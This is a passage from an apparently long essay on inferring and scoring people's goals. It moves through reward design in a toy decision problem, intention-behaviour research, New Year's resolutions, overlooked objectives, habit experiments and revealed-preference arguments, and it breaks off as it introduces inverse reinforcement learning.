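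No such reward exists. Let V(A) and V(B) be the highest totals she can expect starting from each city, and let r(A, B) be the reward for choosing B while living in A, with the other rewards written in the same way. If "always A" is optimal from both cities, then choosing A gives the highest total in each:

r(A, A) + γV(A) = V(A) and r(B, A) + γV(A) = V(B).

If "always B" is optimal from both cities too, then

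r(A, B) + γV(B) = V(A) and r(B, B) + γV(B) = V(B).

So wherever Maria is living, both choices lead to the highest possible total. She could toss a coin every year, or move every year, and still be following an optimal policy. With a reward of 1 a year and γ = 0.9, for example, settling in either city is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and so is switching every year.

A penalty for moving would make switching every year suitably bad, but it would also give Maria a preference for staying where she is. If each move subtracts 2, switching every year is worth 10 − 20 = −10. If she starts in B, however, "always A" is now worth 8 and "always B" is worth 10. Many people do prefer to stay where they are, but Maria would be just as happy to move once and then settle.

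Adding memory to the state solves the problem. Suppose the state also records which city Maria chose first, and she receives 1 for each year she chooses that city and 0 for each year she chooses the other. "Always A" and "always B" are both worth 10 from the start, while switching every year is worth 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.3. The earlier argument no longer applies, because the two policies lead to different states after the first choice, and in each state she should stay in the city she chose first.

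The number of states has gone from two to six, with two before her first choice and four after it. That is manageable, but whoever wrote the reward had to know to record her first choice. Recording her whole history would avoid having to guess. But with two options a year, there are more than a billion possible histories after thirty years, and Maria will live through only one. She would never be in the same state twice, so she could not learn from having been there before. A reward that can depend on the whole history can also be written to favor whatever she happened to do.

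Even the small version can go wrong. Suppose Maria settles in A, then moves to B eleven years later to look after her ill mother. Under the six-state reward, she gets nothing for her years in B. Someone could fix this by adding her mother's health to the state, but they would probably think of it only after seeing Maria move. They would then have to decide whether she had failed at her goal before they could finish writing the goal down.

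## How often do people achieve the goals they state, and what do the figures leave out?

Many of the goals people state are easy to check, such as exercising three times a week or stopping smoking, though a walk or a friendship may be hard to score. Psychologists have spent decades asking people what they intend to do and then recording what they do. This is a fairly generous test, since people choose the goals themselves. The usual summary is that they act on their intentions about half the time.

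### From intention to action

Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, distinguish goal intentions, which name an outcome ("I intend to get fit"), from behavioural intentions, which name an action ("I intend to go to the gym on Monday"). Most of the figures below concern behavioural intentions, and carrying out one of these is different from achieving the goal. Someone can go to the gym every Monday without getting fit, or get fit by cycling to work instead.

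Many studies measure the correlation between what people intend and what they later do. A correlation of 1 would mean that intentions predicted behaviour perfectly, and 0 that they didn't help predict it. Sheeran and Webb cite a pooled correlation of 0.53 from 422 studies. More recent estimates are lower: *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) gives 0.42 across 465 studies, and *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) gives 0.41 for exercise, using 92 studies of 47,548 people. Conner and Norman's figure drops to 0.22 in the studies that also took account of past behaviour, because some of what looks like following through is people intending to keep doing what they already did.

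A correlation between intentions and behavior doesn't measure how many people achieve their goals. If everyone ran exactly half as far as they intended, the correlation between intended and actual distance would be a perfect 1, but nobody would have run as far as they intended.

To test whether intentions cause behaviour, which a correlation cannot show, Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to either a treatment that strengthened their intentions or a control group. The effect was *d* = 0.66 on intentions but only 0.36 on behaviour, where *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intention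 and about 64% on behaviour. For physical activity, McDermott (2016) cites a later meta-analysis with smaller effects, in which a change of 0.45 in intention went with a change of 0.15 in behaviour.

The "half" comes from a simpler calculation. Researchers divide the number of people who intended to act but didn't by the number who intended to. For physical activity, Rhodes and de Bruijn's *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (2013) put this share at 46%.

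*Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) argues that sorting people into successes and failures hides how close the failures came. It also criticises how researchers often measure intentions. They ask a vague question, such as whether someone plans to exercise regularly over the next six months, and then count the minutes that person exercised last week. Intentions also change over time. In one study the paper cites, about half of the variation in people's intentions to exercise was within the same person over time. If a woman intends on Monday to go to Friday's fitness class but by Thursday has decided to go cycling instead, it isn't obvious which intention to compare with what she does on Friday.

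Still, some of the gap is plainly failure. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to carry out an intention after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided. They also report that few people regularly check their bank balances or keep track of what they eat, apparently because they would rather not know.

Simple remedies also help, such as an *if-then plan*, which ties an action to a cue: "if I have finished breakfast, then I will take my pill". Across 94 studies, people who made such plans did better than people who had only formed an intention, with an effect size of 0.65. Across 138 studies, getting people to monitor their progress much more often improved their behaviour, with an effect size of 0.40. These results support Anna Salamon's complaint that people neglect easy habits that would help them achieve their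 goals. If a patient starts taking her pills because she has tied them to breakfast, it is hard to argue that she was skipping them because she valued something else more.

### A year of resolutions

New Year's resolutions are close to a pure case of stated goals, because nobody has to make one. For *A large-scale experiment on New Year’s resolutions* (2020), Oscarsson, Carlbring and colleagues recruited 1,066 members of the Swedish public in the last week of 2016 and had them state their resolutions in their own words. A third of the main resolutions concerned physical health, 20% losing weight and 13% eating habits. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive no support, some support or extended support. During the year, they asked participants to rate their success from 0% to 100%, and counted a rating of 70% or more as success.

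After a year, 55% of those who replied were successful, but only 69% of participants replied. If everyone who didn't reply had failed, the success rate would be 38%, and if they had all succeeded it would be 69%. The participants were also volunteers, who were probably keener than most people. In an earlier study of 200 people that Oscarsson and colleagues describe, 77% were keeping their resolutions after a week, 40% after six months and 19% after two years.

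Participants also had a lot of say in what counted as success. A rating of 70% meant "by and large" keeping the resolutions, while 60% meant only considering trying to keep them, so anyone whose year fell in between had to choose one or the other. People made 1.8 resolutions on average but gave a single rating, so someone who had kept one of two might have chosen almost any number.

To the researchers' surprise, people with extended support reported less success (52.5 on average) than those with some support (62.3) or none (55.9), although they had received advice on setting specific, measurable goals with deadlines. The researchers suggest that a specific goal makes failure easier to notice. Someone who resolved to "take better care of my health" can feel fairly successful after a few long walks, whereas someone who resolved to exercise twice a week knows which weeks they missed. If that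 is the explanation, two people could behave identically all year and get different scores because one of them had set a more specific goal.

Resolutions are also an unrepresentative sample of what people want, because people make them about things they aren't already doing. Their success rate therefore covers goals people find hard and leaves out those they meet every day without mentioning them, such as feeding a pet.

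### The objectives people leave out

People leave goals out even when asked for all of them. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three experiments that tested this with business students. Participants wrote down every objective that mattered to them in an important decision. They then saw a master list of about thirty objectives, ticked the ones relevant to them, and marked any that matched something they had written. The ticked objectives without a match were ones they recognised as relevant but had not thought of themselves.

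| Decision | Usable sample | Objectives ticked | Already on own list | Only recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a full-time business degree | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing a weekend executive degree | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The abstract says that participants omitted "nearly half" of their objectives, but on these averages it was slightly more than half.

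People left out objectives that they considered important. In the first experiment, 71% of participants didn't write down at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest. In the second, the researchers waited a week before asking for rankings, so that people would be less likely to remember which objectives were their own, and 35% had left out the one they ranked first. Within people's top ten, the objectives they had thought of themselves ranked 5.1 on average, and those they had only recognised ranked 5.8.

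The third experiment dealt with a choice the students were actually facing. They had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people. When they rated importance on a nine-point scale, the objectives they had thought of averaged 7.4 and the ones they had missed averaged 6.8.

Bond and colleagues also describe Keeney's work with Seagate Software, which the disc-drive maker Seagate had assembled from about a dozen acquisitions. In 1995 Keeney began helping the company work out its objectives. He interviewed twelve executives for about an hour each, prompted them with questions about topics such as customers and shareholders, and let them revise their lists afterwards. Together they produced 39 objectives, but the average executive had named only 14, or 36%. The group agreed that the combined list described the company's objectives. Their agreement is weaker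 evidence than the students' ticks, because people can assent to a list in a meeting without caring about every item.

Five of the twelve executives had not mentioned "Have significant profits," a goal on the combined list. They very likely cared about profit and may have thought it too obvious to mention, which would also explain some of the students' omissions. Whatever their reason, an evaluator who scored those five only on their stated goals would have ignored whether the company made money.

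### Did the list create the objectives?

A student who reads "provides opportunities to interact with senior managers" on the master list may not have wanted this before reading it. In that case the list has given the student a new objective, and it would be unfair to use it to reinterpret what the student did before.

Bond and colleagues consider a milder version of this objection, that people ticked extra objectives to look thorough. They reply that the participants were anonymous and were unlikely to rate an objective as highly important for that reason. They had also added an invented objective, mentoring other employees, to the final ratings in the internship study, and it scored only 2.9 out of nine.

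This shows that participants were paying attention and didn't endorse everything they were shown, but not that they already had the objectives they ticked. No participant had thought of the mentoring objective or ticked it, so it was likely to score low. An objective that someone had picked up from the list five days earlier could still score high.

*Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), a follow-up, provides better evidence. Some participants received only the names of broad categories, while others were warned that they had missed important objectives and challenged to do better. Both groups came up with more objectives, and the quality didn't fall. The category names might still have suggested objectives, but the warning didn't mention any specific ones. People under pressure to add to a list might invent objectives, but those would probably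 be worse.

The researchers also asked 94 students to list their objectives in choosing a poster, showed them a master list, and asked why they had missed some. The researchers counted 92% as acknowledging that their own lists were incomplete, but the question had told them that people are often surprised by how much they miss, which made it awkward to disagree. The students' explanations are more useful. About half said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they hadn't thought hard enough.

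The students probably already had some of the objectives before they saw the list, while others were new, but the experiments can't show the proportion. It would help to know what the students had done beforehand. If a student never wrote down "near family" but had already turned down every internship more than an hour from home, the list didn't create that objective.

These results only partly excuse people. Half-finished lists are good evidence for Salamon's complaint that people fail to ask themselves what they are trying to achieve. People can also fail at objectives they forgot to state. The man who didn't go to the gym may also have wanted to sleep better, forgotten to mention it, and failed to do it.

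### Habits that serve a purpose

Habits are another reason stated intentions are an incomplete guide to what people are trying to do. Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, prompted 105 adults in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week. Each time, participants reported what they were doing, whether they intended it, and how far they had started it and were carrying it out by habit. They had started 65% of the behaviours out of habit and were carrying out 88% by habit, and 76% were in line with their intentions.

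In *Introducing the Habit Theory and Application Special Interest Group*, Gardner, Lally and Labudek distinguish habitually "deciding" to do something, which means starting it by habit, from habitually "doing" it, which means carrying it out by habit. A woman who always runs after work may set out without deliberating and then think hard about her pace. Someone else may deliberate about whether to visit a new shop and then drive there without thinking about the pedals. Rebar and colleagues found that people started exercise by habit more often than they did other behaviours, but carried it out by habit less often.

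The press release, University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), has a headline that is hard to square with the 76%. The release itself adds that 46% of behaviours were both started by habit and intended. From this one can work out the rest:

- 46% started by habit and intended
- 30% intended but not started by habit
- 19% started by habit and not intended
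- 5% neither

People intended about 71% of the behaviour that habit had started (46 out of 65), compared with about 86% of other behaviour (30 out of 35). Habitual behaviour seems somewhat less likely to be intended than other behaviour, but most of it still is.

A habit is a learned link between a setting and a response, and people often learn the link because the response was useful there. Someone who locks the front door on the way out without thinking about it still does it to keep burglars out. If-then plans work in much the same way, since their whole point is to let a cue set off the action so that the person doesn't have to decide again. (Laboratory tests ask something stricter, namely whether people stop once they no longer want the result.)

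People needn't have a goal in mind while they are acting on it. *Habits in Everyday Life* (Wood, Quinn and Kashy, 2002) describes diary studies in which participants reported every hour on what they were doing and thinking. During activities they did almost daily in the same setting, they tended to be thinking about something else. If asked for their goals at that moment, they might well not have mentioned the one they were acting on.

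The 76% may be too high, because people aren't very good at spotting their own habits. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, studied coffee drinking among 112 students and helping behaviour in an online experiment with 809 adults. They found that people tended to overlook habit and credit inner states such as mood. Someone drinking coffee out of habit when her phone buzzes may report that she meant to have one.

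### Rescoring a missed resolution

Suppose Priya resolves in January to go to the gym four evenings a week. She goes once a week all year, 25% of what she promised herself, and Oscarsson and colleagues would very probably have counted her as a failure. But she also cares about having dinner with her children and getting enough sleep, which she never wrote down because she was already doing both.

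Suppose someone had shown her a list in January, and she had rated the importance of fitness at 8, dinners at 7 and sleep at 5. Dividing each rating by the total of 20 gives weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The table scores four ways her year could have gone, using invented marks out of ten.

| Priya's year | Fitness (0.40) | Dinners (0.35) | Sleep (0.25) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym once a week, evenings at home | 3 | 9 | 8 | 6.35 |
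| Gym four evenings a week, as resolved | 9 | 3 | 5 | 5.90 |
| Gym once a week, other evenings on her phone | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Gym twice a week at lunchtime | 6 | 9 | 8 | 7.55 |

If Priya spent her evenings at home with her family, she did better by missing her target than she would have by meeting it, and her mistake was making the resolution.

She can't claim this for every year. If she spent the evenings on her phone, the year was no better than keeping the resolution under any weighting of these three objectives, just as no weighting favoured Lionhearted's online comments over the unwritten book. The lunchtime plan weakens her claim even if the evenings went well, because it would have made her fitter without affecting dinners or sleep. If she could have followed that plan but never thought of it, Salamon's criticism still applies.

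The verdict on the evenings at home is also sensitive to small changes in the weights. If fitness had a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.40, with the other two in the same proportion as before, keeping the resolution would come out slightly ahead. A small adjustment in December could turn a failure into a success, and Priya would have a strong reason to make it. If she could also add objectives, even the evenings on her phone would do well once she gave enough weight to "keeping up with the news".

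The obvious safeguard is to fix the objectives and their weights in advance, as Priya did. Otherwise, an evaluator can check whether the supposed objective affects her other choices. If dinners matter as much as she says, she should sometimes skip overtime or drinks with colleagues for them, not only the gym.

Priya's own regret is also evidence. Suppose she looks back in December and wishes she had gone to the gym more, even if that meant missing some dinners. An evaluator who insists that she did well is then overruling her, just as Lionhearted's readers would overrule a miserable would-be comedian if they told him that he really wanted to watch television. Her regret is not conclusive, since she may have forgotten how tired she was in March, and how much authority her later judgement should have is a separate question. But the claim that she did well needs more support if she rejects it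 than if she accepts it.

The resolution study offers a little evidence on how often such defences would be true. Oscarsson and colleagues also measured quality of life at the start and end of the year. It rose by an average of 6.7 points among people who rated themselves successful and 0.2 among those who didn't. If most of the unsuccessful had given up their resolutions for something better, one might expect their lives to have improved too. But their quality of life didn't fall either, the difference between the groups was small (*d* = 0.38), and people who feel good in December may rate their own success more generously.

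## What do laboratory tests of goal-directed action measure in people?

A man driving to work pushes down his turn-signal lever. One explanation is a chain of goals. He signals to warn other drivers that he is changing lanes, and he is changing lanes to take the next exit, which is on the quickest route to the office where he earns money to buy things he wants. Another explanation is a chain of habits. A workday morning prompts him to set off, the approach to his exit prompts him to change lanes, and changing lanes prompts him to signal.

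On a workday, both explanations predict the same behaviour. They differ on a Saturday, when he takes the same road to visit a friend who lives several exits further on. If he signals in order to get to the office, he should drive past his usual exit. If seeing the exit is enough to make him signal, he may end up at his workplace. Plenty of drivers have done this and then turned round, so the same person can act out of habit and, soon afterwards, for a goal.

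In laboratory tests of goal-directed action, the experimenter assigns a goal, such as earning snacks or avoiding shocks, and then changes something that should matter to anyone pursuing it. An action counts as goal-directed if it depends on what the person knows about its outcome and on how much they currently want that outcome. This definition is narrower than organising one's behaviour around a goal, but it is easier to test.

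### Taking away the reward

The standard method is the outcome devaluation test, which Adams and Dickinson developed for rats. It has three steps:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unappealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. If pellets still arrived, the rat could learn afresh that pressing was no longer worthwhile.

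Moderately trained rats press a lever less for food they no longer want. After much more training, they keep pressing, and researchers call this a habit.

In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reviewed the evidence and found only one experiment in which longer training had made people's actions habitual, even though Rebar and colleagues found that people start most of their everyday behaviours out of habit. In that experiment, by Tricomi and colleagues, 31 people pressed keys to earn M&Ms or corn chips and then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough. Those with one day's training pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those with three days' training did not.

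De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the effect five times, and the last two attempts closely copied the snack experiment.

| Task | People | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenter disconnected one electrode |
| Press pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenter removed one earpiece |
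| Press keys for coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Some coins now cost points |
| Press keys for snacks, New York | 64 | 1 or 3 days | Participants ate their fill of one snack |
| Press keys for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 or 3 days | Participants ate their fill of one snack |

Longer training did not reliably make people less sensitive to the change in any of the five experiments. In the shock experiment, responses to the signal for the disconnected wrist fell by 74 percentage points on average, and responses to the other signal fell by 2. In New York, the three-day group had pressed the keys an average of 8,642 times, compared with 1,897 for the one-day group, and still pressed less for the snack they were tired of.

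People did not stop pressing altogether, especially in the snack experiments, and some of the remaining presses may have been habits. The training may also have been too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit.

### Did they still want the snack?

Two later teams, Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues, also repeated the snack experiment and found no effect of longer training. But most of their participants, in both training groups, had not adjusted their pressing at all. Both teams concluded that a single day of the task is enough to create habits.

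*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests instead that many of these people still wanted the food. They did not have to eat what they earned, so they could press now and eat it later. They might also have pressed because they thought they were supposed to collect as much as possible, or because they were bored. In an earlier experiment, smokers who had just smoked their fill kept working for cigarettes, knowing they would want them later.

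To avoid this problem, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money. Their 107 students earned pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth the same amount, until they read a message that one of the two would now reduce their winnings. Again, longer training made no difference, but this time 71 of the 107 clearly changed their behaviour, and most of the other 36 changed it somewhat. The 36 rated the loss-making item as more pleasant than the 71 did, which suggests that some of them misunderstood the message.

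When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the two snack studies, they found that people whose liking for the snack had fallen less also changed their pressing less. The correlations were modest, at 0.20 and 0.28, so lingering appetite may not explain everyone who kept pressing. The scoring could also mislead, since in their own data some people who never pressed for the loss-making item were still classed as "insensitive" because they had pressed so little during training that their pressing could hardly drop.

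Calling someone's key-pressing a habit depends on a claim about what they want. A student who is full but keeps pressing to get crisps for the bus home is pursuing a goal, though not the one the experimenter had in mind.

Habits are easier to detect when people have to hurry. In an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, people learned a response to each of four symbols, over either one session or four days, and then had to change two of the responses. Those who had trained for four days made more errors out of habit, but only when they had very little time to prepare. Similarly, a driver who is going somewhere new but is about to take his usual exit out of habit would probably drive past it if a passenger asked where he was going.

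*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game, played outside the laboratory, in which longer training did make people less sensitive to losing the reward. Oddly, the most engaged players, who had the most practice, were more likely to remain goal-directed. Perhaps they cared more about the game and so paid more attention to what their actions achieved.

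Even a clear failure to stop pressing could reflect either an unusually strong habit or unusually weak control over an ordinary one, as de Wit and colleagues point out. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report that a second standard test, in which pressing begins to prevent the reward, doesn't solve the difficulty of detecting habits either.

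### Two carpets and two mountains

The two-stage task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, tests whether people use what they know about how their choices lead to rewards. In one version, the player is a travelling musician who chooses between two magic carpets. One flies to Blue Mountain 70% of the time and to Pink Mountain 30% of the time. The other carpet has the opposite odds. On each mountain the player chooses between two lamps, and the genie inside may give them a gold coin. Each lamp's chance of producing a coin changes slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

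Suppose the player takes the Blue carpet, lands on Pink Mountain by bad luck, and wins a coin. A *model-based* player reasons that Pink Mountain is a good place to be and takes the Pink carpet next time. A *model-free* player registers only that the Blue carpet led to a coin, and takes it again.

Researchers usually assume that people do some of each, and estimate the weight a person gives to the model-based calculation. Call this weight *m*. With invented numbers, suppose the player now thinks that the best lamp on Blue Mountain has a 0.3 chance of a coin and the best lamp on Pink Mountain has a 0.6 chance. The model-based values of the carpets are

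Blue: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.39

Pink: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51.

The model-free values are running scores that go up after a coin and down otherwise. Suppose the recent win has left them at 0.70 for the Blue carpet and 0.40 for the Pink one. The combined values are then

Blue: 0.39*m* + 0.70(1 − *m*) = 0.70 − 0.31*m*

Pink: 0.51*m* + 0.40(1 − *m*) = 0.40 + 0.11*m*.

The Pink carpet has the higher value only if *m* is above about 0.71. The median estimate of *m* was 0.39 among the 17 people in the original study and 0.27 among 206 people in a later one, so most participants' behavior looked like a rather unreflective mixture.

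A low score need not mean that someone was bad at the assigned goal of winning coins. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* notes that the extra effort of planning doesn't earn more in the original task. When the researchers designed a version in which planning earned more, people planned more, though other differences between the versions might also explain this.

### The wrong map

In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) offer a different explanation for the low scores. They argue that many participants were planning, but with a mistaken idea of how the task worked.

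They came to this view by accident. In a blog post, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they recall setting out to study habits and getting results that neither kind of learning could explain. They decided that participants must have misunderstood the task, so they replaced the abstract instructions with a story that explained what happened, including why a journey sometimes ended in the wrong place. The evidence of model-free learning then disappeared.

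In Feher da Silva and Hare's 2018 poster of the same name, 45 people played either the carpet version or a similar one with spaceships. The chances of each journey and each reward were the same as in the original task, but the median weights were 0.76 and 0.79, roughly double the original study's. The groups were small, and the poster compares them with participants from other studies, so the instructions may not account for the whole difference.

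The poster also reports simulations of players who only planned. Some wrongly believed that choosing one of the first-stage symbols halved their later chance of reward. Others learned much more from common journeys than from rare ones. The usual analysis wrongly classified both as mixtures of model-based and model-free learners.

Players in the second group are much more likely to repeat their choice when they get a coin after a common journey, but only slightly more likely to change it when they get one after a rare journey. On average, then, a coin makes them repeat their choice, which the analysis wrongly takes as the sign of model-free learning. The opposite error is also possible. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), Feher da Silva and Hare show that under some conditions purely model-free players produce the pattern that researchers usually attribute to planning.

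Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023) repeated the carpet experiment in *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*. They confirmed that the better instructions made people more model-based, but winning a coin still made people more likely to repeat their choice, whichever journey had led to the coin. The effect was stronger when each option stayed in the same place on the screen, so players could associate it with a particular key. Confusion alone wouldn't obviously produce that difference, since both groups had the same detailed story. So misunderstanding seems to explain much of the apparent model-free behaviour, but probably not all of it.

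Model-free learning in this task is also probably not the same thing as habit in the devaluation test. De Wit and colleagues cite studies in which people with higher model-based scores adjusted better when an outcome lost its value, but model-free scores were unrelated to how well people adjusted. In the phone game, model-free learning was even associated with goal-directed behaviour.

The dispute matters for judging people because the experimenter scores their choices against how the task actually works. A player who avoids a symbol because she thinks it is unlucky is mistaken about the symbol, but she is still trying to win coins and choosing sensibly given what she believes. She needs a better explanation of the game. Advising her to think about the consequences of her choices would not help, because she already does.

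### Is staying motivation or bias?

The question of scoring is even more pressing for persistence tests. In a typical anagram test, an experimenter gives someone very hard or unsolvable anagrams and times how long they keep trying. In a progressive-ratio test, each reward requires more work than the one before, perhaps one key press, then two, then four, and the experimenter records when the person quits. Researchers generally treat staying longer as a sign of greater motivation.

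In tasks where people can switch to something better, staying usually counts against them. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025) observe in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that models of such tasks often include a term for staying, with a name like "perseverance bias" or "stickiness". Molinaro and Collins (2023) describe experiments in *A goal-centric outlook on learning* in which people had to reach either of two equally distant targets as fast as possible. Partway there, a disruption moved them closer to the target they hadn't chosen. Switching was then quickest, but people typically carried on towards their original target.

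Suppose Lena has spent ten minutes on one anagram and has a 2% chance of solving it in the next minute. If the experimenter is timing her persistence, another minute improves her score. Now suppose she could switch to easier anagrams, also worth one point each, and would have a 10% chance of solving one in the next minute. Staying with the hard one now earns her 0.08 fewer points a minute on average, and the experimenter records a bias, even though she could be behaving in the same way for the same reason in both cases.

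The scoring shouldn't differ on the grounds that only the second test offers her anything better to do, because in the first she could go home. The experimenter doesn't count the value of her afternoon, and if the anagram has no solution, giving up early is the sensible choice.

Holton and colleagues think stubbornness that loses points in the laboratory may be useful elsewhere, for three main reasons. Constantly reconsidering a goal takes attention away from carrying it out. Sticking to a goal also protects it from passing temptations, as when someone who decided that morning to cook walks past a takeaway, barely noticing it. And a concrete goal can motivate people when what they ultimately value is too distant or abstract to guide them from one minute to the next, as trying to win does for Nguyen in racquetball.

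This account plausibly explains why people might be stubborn, but it doesn't show that they are stubborn to the right degree. If commitment serves these purposes, people should commit more firmly where temptations are common or information is hard to get. Holton and colleagues say it is an open question whether people can adjust in this way. Some evidence suggests that the stubbornness is selective. In one of their experiments, people increasingly ignored news about the alternatives to their chosen goal, but still responded when the goal itself became less valuable.

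Persistence is not always a sign of motivation either. Holton and colleagues describe a study in which more apathetic people were worse at stopping a sequence of actions at the right moment. Someone still working on the anagrams after half an hour may be determined to solve them, or may just be slow to stop.

### The comedian in the laboratory

Molinaro and Collins point out that most studies give participants a goal and ignore the ones they already have. This can make sensible behaviour look wasteful. In experiments they describe, children fetched objects efficiently when simply asked to fetch them, but added unnecessary steps, such as following patterns on the floor, when asked to do it playfully. Timing the playful children would not have shown what they were trying to do.

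Most adults, though, will happily accept "win coins" as a goal for half an hour. If they also understand the task and have time to think, they can usually change what they do when an outcome stops being worth having. This is good evidence that people's actions are sensitive to outcomes, but it has less bearing on Salamon's complaint that people aren't strategic, because the experimenter has done most of the strategic thinking. Participants know the goal, have only a few keys to choose from, and receive a message when something changes.

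The would-be comedian who trains by watching *Garfield* could do very well on a devaluation test. Suppose he learns that he can never perform again, and he stops watching the cartoon that evening. This would be good evidence that he had been watching it for the sake of his career, so his watching was goal-directed by the test's definition. He would pass even if the cartoon had taught him nothing about comedy. If he kept watching, a psychologist might conclude that it had become a habit, but the comedian might simply like *Garfield*.

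## Can a person's goals be inferred from behaviour instead?

An evaluator who doesn't trust what the comedian says, and doesn't want to assign him a goal, could infer what he wants from how he spends his evenings. Economists call this approach *revealed preference*. When someone picks one available option over another, they conclude that he prefers the one he picked. This seems to respect the comedian because the goal comes from his own conduct, but if whatever he does counts as what he wants, he can't do badly. To find a failure, the evaluator has to say that some of the comedian's choices went against what he wanted, and watching him doesn't seem enough to show which ones.

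### Money for the year 2200

In *Further Than Africa*, the economist Robin Hanson applies this reasoning to people who say they care about the distant future. He points out that nobody uses compound interest to turn a small donation into a huge gift for people living centuries from now, and he suggests that few people care much about those future recipients. When he said so in a talk at Oxford, his audience replied that they gave to charity, that their jobs helped the economy grow, and that someone might steal the money along the way. Hanson asks whether we would believe that a person cared about poor Africans if they made the same excuses for never helping them, even after an offer to multiply each donation by a million.

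Hanson describes a precedent in *Parable of the Multiplier Hole*. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Philadelphia and Boston, to be invested for 200 years. By 1990 the two funds had grown 35-fold and 76-fold after inflation. Hanson asks why nobody has copied Franklin.

Bryan Caplan, another economist, describes on Econlib a man who drinks away the rent money and then says that nothing means more to him than his family. Caplan concludes that the man prefers alcohol to his family's well-being and says otherwise because it sounds better. If Caplan is right, the man hasn't failed at looking after his family, because that wasn't his goal. The same defence would then cover many of the people Anna Salamon calls ineffective.

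The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to this form of argument in *Inefficient Doesn't Mean Indifferent*. When people say they want something but don't use an easy method of getting it, Hanson and Caplan conclude that they don't much want it. Mowshowitz replies that they may just be inefficient. Declining a method shows little about what people want unless they know about it, believe it would work and expect no hidden drawbacks, and many people don't believe that money saved today would reach the distant future. Mowshowitz also repeats Salamon's point that humans are not automatically strategic. People mostly do what others usually do, so they may neglect an easy method just because it is unusual or slightly awkward.

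A donor's beliefs about whether a fund will survive can greatly change how much she expects it to provide. Suppose £1,000 grows by 2% a year after inflation. After 200 years it would be worth about £52,000. A commenter on *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, a post about Hanson's argument, cites an estimate that 99% of organisations die within a century. A donor who believed this would give her fund a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting two centuries, so the expected amount would be about £5. She could sensibly keep her money even if she cared about the people of 2200 as much as Franklin did, and someone who didn't care about them at all would keep it too. Another commenter replied that most of the expected value comes from the possibility that losses will be rare. Even a one in ten chance that the fund is perfectly safe would bring the expected amount above £5,000. We can't tell which of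 these things a donor believes just from her decision not to invest.

Surveys can remove doubt about whether the method works. SoGive's *How do you value lives in the far future versus lives today?* (2019) asked people to imagine one button that would magically save one life today and another that would save 1,000 lives in 500 years. Only 18% chose the one life today. That suggests most people care at least a little about future lives, though they didn't have to give anything up to say so. But experiments described in Nautilus found that people care less about future pain than present pain, so some of the neglect of the future is probably indifference.

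A longer record of behaviour would also help. Caplan had argued that employers can't really want clever staff, because they look at school records when they could give cheap IQ tests. One of Mowshowitz's readers suggested that a single employer's failure to use the tests shows little, but that a century of neglect suggests indifference. Mowshowitz agreed that such neglect is much stronger evidence if the method is well known, easy to copy and reasonably priced. This is a problem for Salamon, whose best examples involve such methods. As typing tutors become cheaper and better known, the two-finger typist looks more foolish for not using one if she wants to type faster, but it also seems less likely that she wants to.

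Hanson's case is more convincing when he can name the goal that people are hiding. In *Heads In The Sand*, he says companies and governments could forecast much better than they do, but accurate forecasts would make managers and officials more accountable than many of them want to be. We could partly test this by letting managers consult forecasts in private. If they then started using them, we would have evidence for his explanation beyond their earlier neglect of forecasts.

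### From behaviour back to reward

Computer scientists have turned this kind of inference into a procedure called *inverse reinforcement learning*. It reverses reinforcement learning by starting with a policy and looking for a reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out early methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give a machine a reward that would make it good at a particular task.

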